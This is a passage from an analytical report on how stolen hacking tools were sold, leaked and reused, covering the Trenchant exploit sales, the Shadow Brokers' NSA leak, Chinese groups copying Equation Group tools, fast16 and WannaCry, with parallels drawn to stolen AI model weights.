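Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* draws on court documents to describe how Williams and the broker, Operation Zero, overcame their lack of trust. Williams first wrote to the broker in April 2022 under a false name. They agreed on $240,000 for the first tool, with more to follow once Operation Zero had confirmed that it worked. Williams would also be paid for updates, such as a new version that got round a patch that had disabled the exploit.

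The later contracts had a similar structure. For the eighth tool, in June 2025, Williams was to get $300,000 at once and $100,000 in each of two later months. The broker therefore never had to risk the whole price on an untested exploit. Williams had a reason to deliver working code because he wanted the later payments and further sales. Operation Zero advertised publicly for exploits, so it needed other sellers to believe that it would pay.

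The contracts promised Williams about $4 million, of which he had collected roughly $1.3 million when the FBI caught him. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, a figure that also appears in the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* (2025). The figure seems to come from Williams himself, who had told FBI agents that two of the eight tools alone were worth about that much. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that in May 2026 the court ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution, on top of an earlier $1.3 million.

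By any of these figures, Williams sold the tools for much less than they were worth to their owner. Trenchant could sell the same product openly to several governments, while Williams had to find a buyer who would accept stolen goods. Still, his buyer promised him many times the value of all the bitcoin sent to the Shadow Brokers' address.

The private sale gave the broker an exclusive product for a short time at most. Williams discovered that another broker, in South Korea, was reselling some of the code he had sold to the Russians. The US Treasury, which imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that the firm had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Selling privately did not protect Williams either. In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced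 Williams to 87 months in prison.

### The Coruna iPhone exploits

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a set of 23 iPhone exploits that several groups had obtained. Google first captured parts of the set in February 2025, when a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using the exploits against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted the same exploits on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using them on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

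Google could not establish how the exploits changed hands, but thought their spread suggested an active market for "second hand" zero-days. Coruna is also a counterexample to Miller's claim that a patch makes an exploit worthless. Apple had fixed one of the main flaws in January 2024, but all three groups were still using it in 2025 against people who had not updated their phones. A patched exploit is worth less to a spy agency whose target installs updates, but a criminal can make money from whoever is still vulnerable.

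Several reports connect Coruna to Trenchant, and some readers have then connected it to Williams. The evidence for the Trenchant connection is moderate. The Hacker News reports that the security company iVerify saw similarities between Coruna and earlier tools from developers affiliated with the US government. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. Both knew the company's iPhone tools, but they spoke anonymously, and Google's report names neither L3Harris nor Williams.

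There is no public evidence that Williams supplied Coruna. Prosecutors have never said which software his eight tools attacked. The dates would fit, since he was selling from 2022 to 2025 and Coruna works on iPhone software released up to December 2023. The number of tools does not rule him out, because Trenchant sold both single components and larger tools that combined several, so eight stolen items could contain more than eight exploits. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that TechCrunch mentioned the Williams case but the route of the leak remained unclear. The surveillance company whose customer used Coruna first could also have been the source.

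### Which obstacles the group could have avoided

The Shadow Brokers chose the all-pay rule, the lack of a fixed closing date and the public payment address. They could have changed all three and still sold the same tools, and they mostly did when they moved to the price list and then the subscription.

If the Zcash deposits were real subscription payments, the group's income rose after these changes, perhaps because the auction's design had put buyers off. But the WannaCry attack had in the meantime shown how well the group's tools worked, which could also explain the increase.

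Any stolen secret is also hard to sell because the buyer cannot fully inspect it, the thief can keep a copy, and both sides are usually breaking the law. Williams and Operation Zero reduced the inspection problem by spreading out the payments, and reduced the danger of patches by agreeing on updates. Both solutions required a seller who would still be reachable in six months and could repair an exploit that stopped working. The Shadow Brokers would have found this difficult even with a willing broker, because they were hiding from the NSA and the files they released contained no source code for building a new version.

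## Whether the auction was a real attempt to sell

The obstacles to selling stolen tools explain the Shadow Brokers' small takings only if the group was trying to sell, which many observers doubted from the first week. If the group staged the auction to get attention, or worked for a government, the lack of bids is weak evidence of what a thief who wanted money could earn. Nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers, so outsiders can only infer their motives from how they ran the sale and what they wrote and when.

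### Signs that the group wanted money

The group kept changing its offer in ways that should have made buyers more willing to pay. It stopped keeping losing bidders' money, priced tools individually and lowered the price of its Windows tools. It also took orders by email, where a sale would bring no publicity.

The group may have started preparing to sell tools individually less than three weeks into the auction. According to a timeline in emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers*, a December 2016 post on a national security blog, it signed the files for its December direct sale on 1 September. But that date may not be genuine, because a digital signature takes its date from the signer's computer clock, which the signer can set to any date.

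In a post of 1 October 2016, which emptywheel quotes, the group also addressed why buyers hesitated. It argued that two parties cannot exchange secrets unless one trusts the other. It added that a seller who took the money and delivered nothing would make no further sales, and that the group had more to sell. The argument is sensible, but bidders had no earlier sale by which to judge the group.

In its January 2017 farewell, the group claimed that it had only ever wanted money. "Despite theories, it always being about bitcoins," it wrote, and it described its free releases and political talk as marketing, according to IBTimes UK. This claim doesn't establish that the auction was a real attempt to sell, because a spy agency posing as criminals would have written the same thing.

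Four months later the group contradicted itself. emptywheel's *Shadow Brokers* (2017) quotes the group's post of 16 May: "This is always being about theshadowbrokers vs theequationgroup." The post also said the group had no interest in stealing grandmothers' retirement money, and it advertised the monthly subscription. WannaCry had begun to spread four days earlier, which gave the group a reason to distance itself from ordinary crime. Neither this account of its motives nor the earlier one is reliable, and the group was asking for money both times.

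### Signs that the auction was for show

Many people found the target of one million bitcoin absurd. In the auction's first days, IBTimes UK quoted Weaver calling it a joke "designed to distract". He added that bitcoin is so easy to trace that laundering even $1 million of it would be "frankly lunacy". Fortune wrote on 16 August that most people considered the auction a clever ploy for attention.

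The number proves little, because it was never the price of the file. Weaver's point about laundering is harder to dismiss. A seller who expected a large sum would have wanted a safe way to spend it, but the group did not switch to less traceable currencies until 2017.

Mikko Hypponen, chief research officer of the security company F-Secure, also suspected a publicity stunt, since an auction keeps people talking. But he acknowledged that serious buyers might be making offers privately. In that case, the public auction would have been an advertisement, and the bitcoin address would not show how much the group earned. No such offers are publicly known.

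According to IBTimes UK, an unnamed former employee of Tailored Access Operations said the free files were interesting but far from the agency's best, and that a seller who had the rest would have offered it first because it would sell for much more. The group did have better tools, the Windows set, but left them out of the auction. A careful seller might hold back its best tools until buyers trusted it, but would be unlikely to advertise the auction file as "the best files".

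Bidders also had reason to think the file would soon be free. WikiLeaks said within days that it had obtained the archive and would release it, though it is not known to have done so. If the Shadow Brokers supplied that copy themselves, they cannot have been very serious about selling the file to a single winner.

The first notice was partly aimed at the NSA. It invited the Equation Group to bid to keep the files secret, and told everyone else they could annoy the Equation Group by pushing up the price. By the end of October the Shadow Brokers were blunter, writing, "When you are ready to make the bleeding stop, payus." This is close to extortion, demanding money from the owner of stolen material in return for not releasing it. An extortionist also wants money, but he needs a public threat more than he needs rival bidders. That could explain why the Shadow Brokers put so much effort into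 publicity and so little into reassuring buyers.

### The case for a state

The auction began a few weeks after WikiLeaks published emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee (DNC). The US government formally blamed Russia for that theft on 7 October 2016. On 14 October NBC reported that the CIA was preparing a cyberattack on Russia in response, and the next day the Shadow Brokers called off their auction. At the end of the month they mocked the NBC report, complained that the DNC hack was getting more attention than their own, and urged people to hack or disrupt the presidential election.

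emptywheel suggested that the group's releases might be a warning against retaliating. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who gave journalists the NSA's surveillance files in 2013, had made a similar argument on Twitter in the first days. He thought that circumstantial evidence pointed to Russia, and that the leak told Washington that somebody could prove which attacks had come from the hacked NSA server. This could embarrass the United States badly if the targets included its allies. The list of supposedly hacked servers that the group published in October fits Snowden's argument, because it was of little use for breaking into anything but appeared to show whom the NSA had attacked, including many universities.

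The dates are suggestive, but Russian hacking was in the news so often that autumn that almost any post would have appeared close to a story about it. A seller whose auction was failing would also have had reason to mention the biggest story of the day.

One prediction based on the theory that the group was Russian turned out to be wrong. Jake Williams, a malware expert who founded Rendition Infosec, pointed out that the January farewell came just before Donald Trump's inauguration, and said that if the group was Russian, it would not be able to release the tools once Trump was in office. The group released its most damaging files that April. On the other hand, it presented the first of the April releases partly as a protest against Trump's missile strike on a Syrian airfield, which Russian forces also used.

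In *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?*, an essay from May 2017, the security writer Bruce Schneier settled on Russia by elimination. He reasoned that the culprit had to be able to steal from the NSA and willing to publish what it took. He thought Israel and France could have done it but would not have risked American anger, and that North Korea and Iran probably lacked the skill. That left Russia and China, and China was trying to get along with the United States at the time. He ruled out a whistleblower because one would have published sooner and chosen documents about what the agency was doing and to whom.

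However, a state has a strong reason not to publish stolen tools, because while they are secret it can use them against other countries and recognise them when the NSA uses them. Schneier argued that a state would publish once embarrassing the NSA was worth more than the intelligence it would lose, for example because the NSA had discovered the theft, but he admitted that he did not know why that point had come. By the end of the month he had further doubts, because the careless releases looked more like the work of a lone hacker or a small group.

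The group's broken English doesn't settle the matter either. ITPro's *Was an insider behind the NSA hack?* describes a linguistic analysis that pointed to an English speaker inside the agency, and Schneier noticed American cultural references. But a foreign intelligence service could also employ someone fluent enough to fake broken English.

### Whether criminals would have used the tools themselves

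Schneier also argued that the group could not be ordinary criminals, because criminals would have built the exploits into worms and viruses and profited from them directly instead of publishing them.

This argument works against an established gang, but less well against someone who merely had the files. Making money by using an exploit requires victims and a way to collect and launder payments. Peter Williams, the Trenchant executive, stole exploits and sold them without attacking anyone. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that the sellers might have been unscrupulous security professionals who came across the files, had no contacts among serious criminals or spies, and were afraid that the NSA would trace any attack back to them. They might have released samples to build a reputation and attract buyers. But someone so afraid of the NSA would be unlikely to taunt it in public for a year.

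Schneier's other reason for excluding criminals, which also excluded hackers who found the files by chance, was the three-year gap between the newest files and the first release. He thought it too dangerous for private individuals to hold such material for that long. But if the Shadow Brokers copied an old collection in 2016, they had not held it for three years.

### How the files left the NSA

How the files got out affects who could have had them. Breaking into the NSA's internal network would take great skill, but almost any competent hacker might have copied the files from an employee's home computer.

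The group said it had traced the Equation Group's traffic to its source and hacked it. Most experts at first had a similar theory, that the NSA had left its tools exposed on a staging server, an outside computer its operators use to launch attacks. The first release included the kind of scripts and working notes such a server would hold.

Analysts disagreed about where the tools offered in December 2016 had been stolen from. Hacker House, Hickey's security company, thought a staging server was the more likely source because most of the tools were finished programs without their source code. A pseudonymous researcher called the Grugq thought they came from inside the NSA's classified network. He argued that operators take only the tools they need for one job, so that a captured server reveals little, and that this collection was too varied to fit that practice.

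The April 2017 release made it much less likely that the files had all come from a single exposed server. It included presentations and operational notes that Schneier was sure the NSA would never have put on an outside machine. He credited Weaver with the theory that the files came from several sources, some of them inside the agency. In May the group named the directories that it said two of the items came from. The blog emptywheel took this as a claim to have seen the NSA's own file system, but had not verified the claim.

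Harold Martin was the first publicly known suspect. He worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, and the FBI arrested him on 27 August 2016, two weeks after the auction opened. The Shadow Brokers posted again the next day and continued for more than a year while he was in custody, so he was not writing their messages. He could still have been their source, knowingly or not. emptywheel cites Washington Post reports that he had taken 75 percent of the Tailored Access Operations unit's hacking tools, and that former officials considered the Shadow Brokers' tools identical to ones he had taken.

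Prosecutors charged Martin with 20 counts (Fortune, 2017). He pleaded guilty to one, and they dropped the other 19, according to Paganini's *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stealing classified data*. He admitted stealing secret documents, on paper and in digital form, from the late 1990s until August 2016 and keeping them in his house and car, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, which does not mention the Shadow Brokers. Officials never found proof that he had shared the material with anyone, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019), but that does not rule out a hacker having copied it without his knowledge.

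The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison* says Nghia Pho, a developer in Tailored Access Operations, took Top Secret material home between 2010 and March 2015. A judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison in 2018. He resembles the unnamed employee in a 2016 Washington Post story, which said that officials had discovered a second theft of hacking tools in the summer of 2015. An official told the newspaper that this person was not thought to have shared the material with another country.

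In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian government hackers had taken NSA files from the home computer of someone who worked for the agency, after Kaspersky's antivirus software helped them find the files. Later press reports identified this person as Pho. Kaspersky denied helping any government. It said its software had flagged Equation Group malware on an American home computer in 2014 and uploaded an archive, which the company then deleted. It also said the computer had been infected through pirated software, so other hackers could have got in.

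If Russian spies got Pho's files, they had NSA tools, but that would not show that the Shadow Brokers' collection came from him. The Justice Department's announcement of his sentence mentions neither Kaspersky nor the Shadow Brokers.

In 2017 IBTimes UK relayed a CyberScoop report, based on two anonymous sources, that investigators were also looking beyond Martin for a disgruntled former NSA employee, who has never been named. As far as is publicly known, prosecutors have never charged anyone with supplying the Shadow Brokers or belonging to the group. The courts established only that Martin and Pho illegally kept secret material at home.

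Researchers are still making discoveries in the files. *Fast16* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company SentinelOne uncovered a 2005 sabotage program that appeared in the leak and may have been American. The finding concerns what the NSA may have built and does not help identify the sellers.

### What each motive would mean for stolen weights

If the Shadow Brokers were criminals who tried to sell the tools and failed, their case supports the idea that a thief can hold something very valuable and find almost nobody willing to pay for it. That idea would apply mainly to anonymous sellers without contacts, since Peter Williams found a buyer.

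If a government ran the operation, the amount the auction raised does not show what the tools could have sold for, and a failed sale was not the reason for the free release. The closest parallel would then be a state that steals a rival country's model and publishes it to do damage. By Schneier's reasoning, the state would become more willing to publish the model as it aged, because exclusive access to an outdated model is worth less.

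The evidence best fits mixed motives, because the group combined taunts, politics and requests for money for over a year, often in the same post. It may have wanted to humiliate the NSA while welcoming any bitcoin it received. In that case, a more businesslike seller could probably have earned more from the same tools. It would also be less clear that the group published the tools because the auction failed. A thief with a grudge against an AI developer might similarly publish the weights after a half-hearted attempt to sell them, or even after a successful sale.

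## How the tools were released for free, and who already had them

The Shadow Brokers gave away files five times between August 2016 and April 2017. Only the last release led to worldwide damage, although Microsoft had patched the most dangerous flaws a month earlier. By then, two Chinese hacking groups had been using their own versions of NSA tools for at least a year.

### What each release added

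The firewall sample released in August 2016 forced Cisco to issue emergency patches. Lemos (2017) reports in *Hacker Group ‘ShadowBrokers’ Release NSA Exploits After Auction Fails* that the files matched descriptions in the NSA documents Edward Snowden had leaked. The October list of hacked servers was mainly useful to the servers' owners, who could now check them for intruders.

Most of the 61 Windows files released in January 2017 were parts of three malware platforms that Kaspersky had described two years earlier, which probably explains why its products already detected 44 of them. The group said it was releasing the files because antivirus programs could detect many of them. It therefore lost little by giving them away. But Jake Williams, the malware expert, told Lemos that other governments and criminals would take the programs apart within weeks to learn how they worked.

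On 8 April the group published the password to the auction file in a Medium post addressed to President Trump. Software makers had already fixed the flaws that most of the file's Linux tools exploited, according to the podcast *Unresolved*.

Six days later the group released the Windows tools and the bank files under the title "Lost in Translation". The release included FuzzBunch, the framework for launching exploits, and DanderSpritz, a framework that an intruder uses after getting in. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) describes DanderSpritz as a modular collection of tools for staying on a machine, exploring it, evading antivirus software and moving to other machines on the network.

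The group wrote that "this week is being about money" and hinted that it had more, so its largest free release was probably also an advertisement for the subscription it announced a month later.

### EternalBlue and DoublePulsar

EternalBlue works without a password and without anyone at the computer clicking on anything. It exploits a flaw in the first version of Server Message Block (SMB), the protocol Windows uses to share files. Newer versions existed by 2017, but many computers still accepted the old one. The release also contained EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, which exploit a closely related flaw.

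DoublePulsar is an implant that an intruder can install after such an exploit has worked. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gives it almost complete control of the machine. It mainly waits for instructions and loads whatever program the intruder sends. That program could be a spying tool or ransomware, so a criminal who could write only ordinary malware could use the NSA's tools to deliver it.

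### The defenders' head start

On 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a listing of their Windows folders. Itkin and Cohen consider the listing a clear sign that the group had DanderSpritz and the Eternal exploits. The NSA would have recognised the names and could have worked out what the group might publish next.

The group was also offering to sell what it called a zero-day exploit against SMB. SecurityWeek's *US-CERT Issues Warning After Hackers Offer SMB Zero-Day* links this offer to a warning from the United States Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), the government's computer security advice service. On 16 January, US-CERT's *SMB Security Best Practices* (2017) recommended turning off the first version of SMB and blocking file-sharing traffic at the edge of an organisation's network. Administrators could do both two months before there was a patch, without knowing what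 the flaw was.

According to the Washington Post, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone might have stolen EternalBlue. Microsoft then cancelled its February security updates and combined them with March's. On 14 March it published the patch for EternalBlue and the related exploits in security bulletin MS17-010. Two days later, US-CERT's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017) encouraged everyone to install it. These dates fit a warning in January or February but do not prove that the warning caused the delay.

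The Shadow Brokers suggested that they had given everyone fair notice, but only after WannaCry had begun to spread. In the post of 16 May that emptywheel quotes, they wrote that the April release came "90 days from theequationgroup show and tell, 30 days from Microsoft patch". Those counts are roughly right, since 14 April was 96 days after the folder listing and 31 days after the patch. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so the group may have been claiming to follow the same custom.

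If the group had published the tools in January instead of only listing them, no Windows computer would have had a patch for EternalBlue.

But Microsoft had not fixed everything by April. Itkin and Cohen found that the release included an exploit called EpMo, which used a flaw that Microsoft seems to have patched on 9 May without announcing it. For 25 days, anyone could download the exploit while the flaw was still unpatched. EpMo was less dangerous than EternalBlue because it only helps someone who already has access to a machine gain full control of it. As far as Itkin and Cohen knew, nobody had publicly mentioned EpMo before they did in 2021, although it had been on GitHub for four years.

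### Why the patch did not end the danger

Many organisations postpone updates because they require restarting machines or might break other software. Microsoft also no longer supported Windows XP and some other versions, and only customers who paid for extended support could get the March patch for them. Microsoft released a free patch for those versions on 13 May, the day after WannaCry began to spread.

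Researchers could estimate how many computers were infected with DoublePulsar by scanning the internet, because the implant answers a particular query from anyone who sends it. One count was more than 10,000 a week after the release, and the figure passed 200,000 within a few weeks. These numbers are approximate, since a scan misses computers behind a firewall and may count machines that researchers set up as bait. But they show that many people had started using the tools before the first famous attack.

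Installing the patch also did not necessarily remove an intruder who had arrived earlier. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes attacks in which the hackers used DoublePulsar to load a second program that let them return even after DoublePulsar was gone.

The tools also improved after their release. In February 2018 the researcher Sean Dillon adapted several of the exploits to work on every unpatched version of Windows released since Windows 2000, and added them to Metasploit, the public testing toolkit. He was skilled enough to do this without the source code, though not having it made the work harder.

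A patch was still by far the best defence. The developer of a stolen AI model would not have this defence, because it cannot update a copy on somebody else's computer.

### Buckeye

In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group it calls Buckeye had used an Equation Group tool before the Shadow Brokers released it. Other companies call the group APT3 or Gothic Panda. Researchers have linked it to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

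Symantec examined malware from a series of attacks. In the earliest, on 31 March 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Both times, it used an exploit program that Symantec named Bemstour to install a variant of DoublePulsar. These two attacks came more than four months before the Shadow Brokers first appeared and over a year before they released the Windows tools.

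Bemstour relied on two Windows flaws. One was the flaw that EternalRomance and EternalSynergy exploit. The other helped the attackers find their way around the computer's memory, and no known NSA tool used it. Symantec reported this second flaw to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it in March 2019. Some later accounts say that Buckeye was using EternalBlue in 2016, but Symantec's report describes a different exploit for a related flaw.

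How Buckeye got these tools is much less certain than when it used them. Its version of DoublePulsar worked on newer versions of Windows than the leaked one and had an extra layer of disguise, which the original developers might have added. It therefore probably did not come from the same set of files as the leaked version. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, which suggested to Symantec that it had obtained only a few tools.

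Symantec thought the evidence best supported the explanation that Buckeye had recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and built its own version of the tools from that recording. It thought Buckeye was less likely to have got them from a poorly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider, but it called their origin unknown. CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the European Union's institutions, was even more cautious and wrote that the group "may have used" an Equation Group tool.

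Buckeye's other known tools disappeared in mid-2017, and the United States indicted three alleged members that November. But somebody kept using Bemstour, which turned up in attacks in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam during 2017. The newest version Symantec found appears to date from 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw. Buckeye may have passed the tool on or continued under another identity.

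### Jian

The evidence of copying is stronger in the second case. Early in 2017 the incident response team at the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught an exploit and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft attributed it to APT31, another Chinese group. The exploit, which Itkin and Cohen call Jian, gives full control of a Windows computer to someone who already has limited access. Microsoft patched the flaw in the same March updates that stopped EternalBlue.

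Itkin and Cohen, of the Israeli security company Check Point, obtained a sample of Jian four years later. It contained an unusual table of settings for different versions of Windows. When they searched a collection of malware for the same table, they found two files from the April 2017 release, EpMo and EpMe. EpMe is an Equation Group exploit for the same flaw that Jian attacks.

Two teams can discover a flaw independently, so the researchers compared the programs in detail. Both programs placed fake graphics objects in memory in nearly the same order, although the order did not matter. Both also used the same arbitrary values, including a print job numbered 5, a window named "h" and a document name made of two characters that make no sense together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Itkin and Cohen concluded that one program was almost certainly a copy of the other. They considered it very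 unlikely that both had copied an unknown third program.

Several clues indicated that Jian was the copy. It contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code made sense in the American tool, EpMe, because EpMe shared some of its code with EpMo, which did work on Windows 2000, but it would not have made sense in a Chinese original. Equation Group exploits had also named their windows "h" since at least 2008. Jian's developers also left a message in it that referred to an "overflow", a different kind of flaw, which suggests they did not fully understand what they were copying.

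The dates support the same conclusion. The leaked framework dates from 2013, while Jian's core is timestamped October 2014 and the finished tool May 2015. The copied code is good evidence even if these dates are wrong.

Itkin and Cohen were confident that APT31 had the actual exploit files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions, and not just recorded network traffic. They were less sure how APT31 got them. It might have captured them during an NSA attack on a Chinese target or on a third party's network that APT31 was also monitoring, or stolen them from the NSA's own attack servers. They also inferred from Lockheed Martin's role that APT31's target was probably American, but Lockheed Martin had not said so. In December, Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group’s Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) used milder language, calling Jian "heavily inspired by" the Equation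 Group's exploit.

Both cases make a stolen exploit less attractive to a buyer. Each time the NSA used a tool, it risked giving the target enough to make a copy, so even an honest seller could not have promised that nobody else had it.

They also let us compare secret and public possession of similar tools. Buckeye seems to have used its tools to steal information from selected targets, and years passed before anyone connected either group's exploits to the NSA. Neither group's use of them led to anything like WannaCry. This supports the claim that a free release does more harm than a transfer to one careful owner, although successful spying is also less likely to be noticed than ransomware, so its harm is harder to measure.

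### Whether the NSA should have told Microsoft sooner

The NSA had kept EternalBlue for more than five years before it warned Microsoft, according to the Washington Post. On 14 May 2017, two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised American intelligence agencies for stockpiling software flaws. He compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and argued that governments should report flaws to software makers instead of storing, selling or exploiting them.

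Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, replied the next day that the NSA had not developed a tool for holding data to ransom and that whoever had put the attack together was to blame. This did not answer Smith's complaint about keeping the flaw secret.

The White House gave a fuller reply that November, when it published the rules agencies use to decide whether to disclose a flaw. Rob Joyce, its cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of Tailored Access Operations, argued that the government needed to keep some flaws secret to gather intelligence, identify criminals and respond to attacks.

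Others thought Microsoft was shifting the blame. Alex Abdo, of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, said the company should remain accountable for selling a vulnerable product. Critics also objected that Microsoft had at first withheld the patch from users of older Windows versions who did not pay for support.

The government's argument depends on how likely others are to learn of the flaw. Buckeye was exploiting one of the flaws behind the Eternal tools a year before Microsoft fixed it, and APT31 may have used Jian for more than two years. An earlier warning from the NSA would have helped the victims of both groups. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) adds that once one outsider has adopted a tool, other attackers can do so in the same way.

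There is no public evidence that the NSA knew about either group's copies, so this criticism benefits from hindsight. But an agency that uses an exploit against skilled opponents should expect some of them to capture it. Earlier disclosure would have given people about four years instead of one month to install the patch or replace their computers. It would not have protected everyone, since some people ignored the patch in 2017 and would have done the same in 2013.

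### What the files revealed nine years later

The April 2017 release also contained a list that NSA operators used to recognise other hackers' software on computers the NSA had broken into. Most of its instructions were to treat a program as friendly or to pull back. For fast16, the 2005 sabotage program that SentinelOne uncovered, the list read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The leak did not include fast16 itself.

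In October 2017, somebody uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019 and matched it to the list by a file path inside the program that contained the same name. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* recounts how he tried for years to work out what the program did. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, succeeded with the help of AI and announced their results in April 2026.

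SentinelOne found that fast16 secretly altered the results of high-precision calculations. It also spread through a facility's network, so that engineers who repeated a calculation on another machine would get the same wrong answer. SentinelOne could not determine which calculations it targeted. A month later, Symantec confirmed that it attacked two engineering programs and concluded that its makers almost certainly wanted to disrupt simulations of nuclear detonations.

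The country behind fast16 and its target are less certain. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation, told Zetter Zero Day that the evidence pointed to Iran's weapons programme as the target, but he could not rule out North Korea or Syria. The United States, Israel or another ally probably made it, though nobody has admitted it.

Reports also differ on how far fast16 predates Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges. SentinelOne says at least five years, which is roughly the time until researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. Symantec says about two, which is roughly the time until Stuxnet was first active in 2007. Zetter considers the two programs contemporaries, because Stuxnet's makers were already registering internet domains for it in November 2005.

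Researchers could not explain that one entry until the leaked list had been public for nine years. With better analysis tools, they may well learn more from the rest of the collection. In July 2026 SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team, published a test based on the fast16 investigation. It measures whether an AI model can do such an analysis by itself and correct its conclusions when new evidence contradicts them.

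## What WannaCry and NotPetya did with the released tools

WannaCry began to spread 28 days after the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, and NotPetya struck 46 days later. Both used the exploit to move between Windows computers, although Microsoft had released a patch in March. WannaCry was a clumsy attempt to collect ransoms from anyone it could reach, and it would probably have stayed small without the leak. NotPetya was an attack on Ukraine disguised as ransomware, and it could also spread using stolen passwords, a method that didn't rely on the NSA's tools.

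### How WannaCry spread

The first infections appeared in Asia on Friday 12 May 2017, at about 07:45 UTC. WannaCry probably got in through computers that accepted file-sharing requests from the internet, rather than through infected emails, as early reports assumed.

On each machine, WannaCry encrypted the user's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin within three days, or $600 within seven. It also looked for other vulnerable computers on the same network and at random internet addresses. When it found one, it broke in with EternalBlue and used DoublePulsar to install a copy of itself, which then did the same. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) put the total at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Other estimates exceed 300,000 computers in 150 countries.

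Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it about seven hours after the first infections. After that, copies that could reach the address neither locked files nor spread. Two variants with new addresses appeared over the next three days, and researchers registered those too, including one registered by Matt Suiche, who had examined the leaked bank files. Within four days there were few new infections, so WannaCry did most of its damage in the one working day when it spread unchecked.

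Kaspersky found that 98 percent of the computers affected by WannaCry ran Windows 7 and fewer than 0.1 percent ran Windows XP, although many accounts blame the attack on XP machines. When the security company Kryptos Logic tried to infect XP computers through the exploit, WannaCry failed to load or the machine crashed before any files were encrypted. Windows 7 users could get the patch for free, so Microsoft's decision to charge for the XP patch explains very few of the infections.

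### The cost to the National Health Service

WannaCry's damage to England's National Health Service (NHS) is unusually well documented, though the attackers did not single out the NHS. The National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of these out of their devices. The other 46 were not counted as infected but reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 GP practices.

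Five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of more than 19,000, based on the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments. As far as the authorities know, no NHS organisation paid the ransom.

Every infected NHS organisation had computers that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems, had sent out critical alerts in March and April, but the health department had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Better-managed firewalls would have protected the trusts even without the patch.

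The usual figure for WannaCry's cost to the NHS is £92 million, from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018). This includes £19 million in lost patient care and £73 million for computer support. Both are estimates rather than totals of actual bills. Officials calculated the lost care by assuming that the attack had disrupted 1 percent of NHS services for a week. They based nearly all of the computer support figure on guesses about how much help each organisation would have needed, given its size and how badly WannaCry had affected it. The department warned that it could not estimate the cost with certainty.

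A later study, described in Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions*, instead used observed changes in hospital activity. It valued the activity lost at infected trusts at £5.9 million and found no rise in deaths, but it had no data from GP practices and did not count the cost of computer support. In October 2025, a health minister still gave the official estimate of £92 million in a written answer to Parliament (Ahmed, 2025, *NHS*).

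### Who was behind WannaCry, and what they earned

By 14 June 2017 WannaCry's victims had made 327 payments averaging about $400, for a total of about $130,600. That was at most one payment for every 600 infected machines. Experts had advised victims not to pay because nobody seemed to be getting their files back. The attackers had given all victims the same three bitcoin addresses, which made it hard to tell who had paid.

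Even so, the attackers, who got the exploit for free, collected 51.6 bitcoin, almost five times as much as the Shadow Brokers had received at their public address.

The United States and Britain formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, but North Korea has denied involvement. On 6 September 2018, US prosecutors announced charges against a programmer named Park Jin Hyok (PBS NewsHour, *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack*, 2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes him as a member of the Lazarus Group, a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean government. He had worked for more than ten years for Chosun Expo, a company that prosecutors consider a front for the government.

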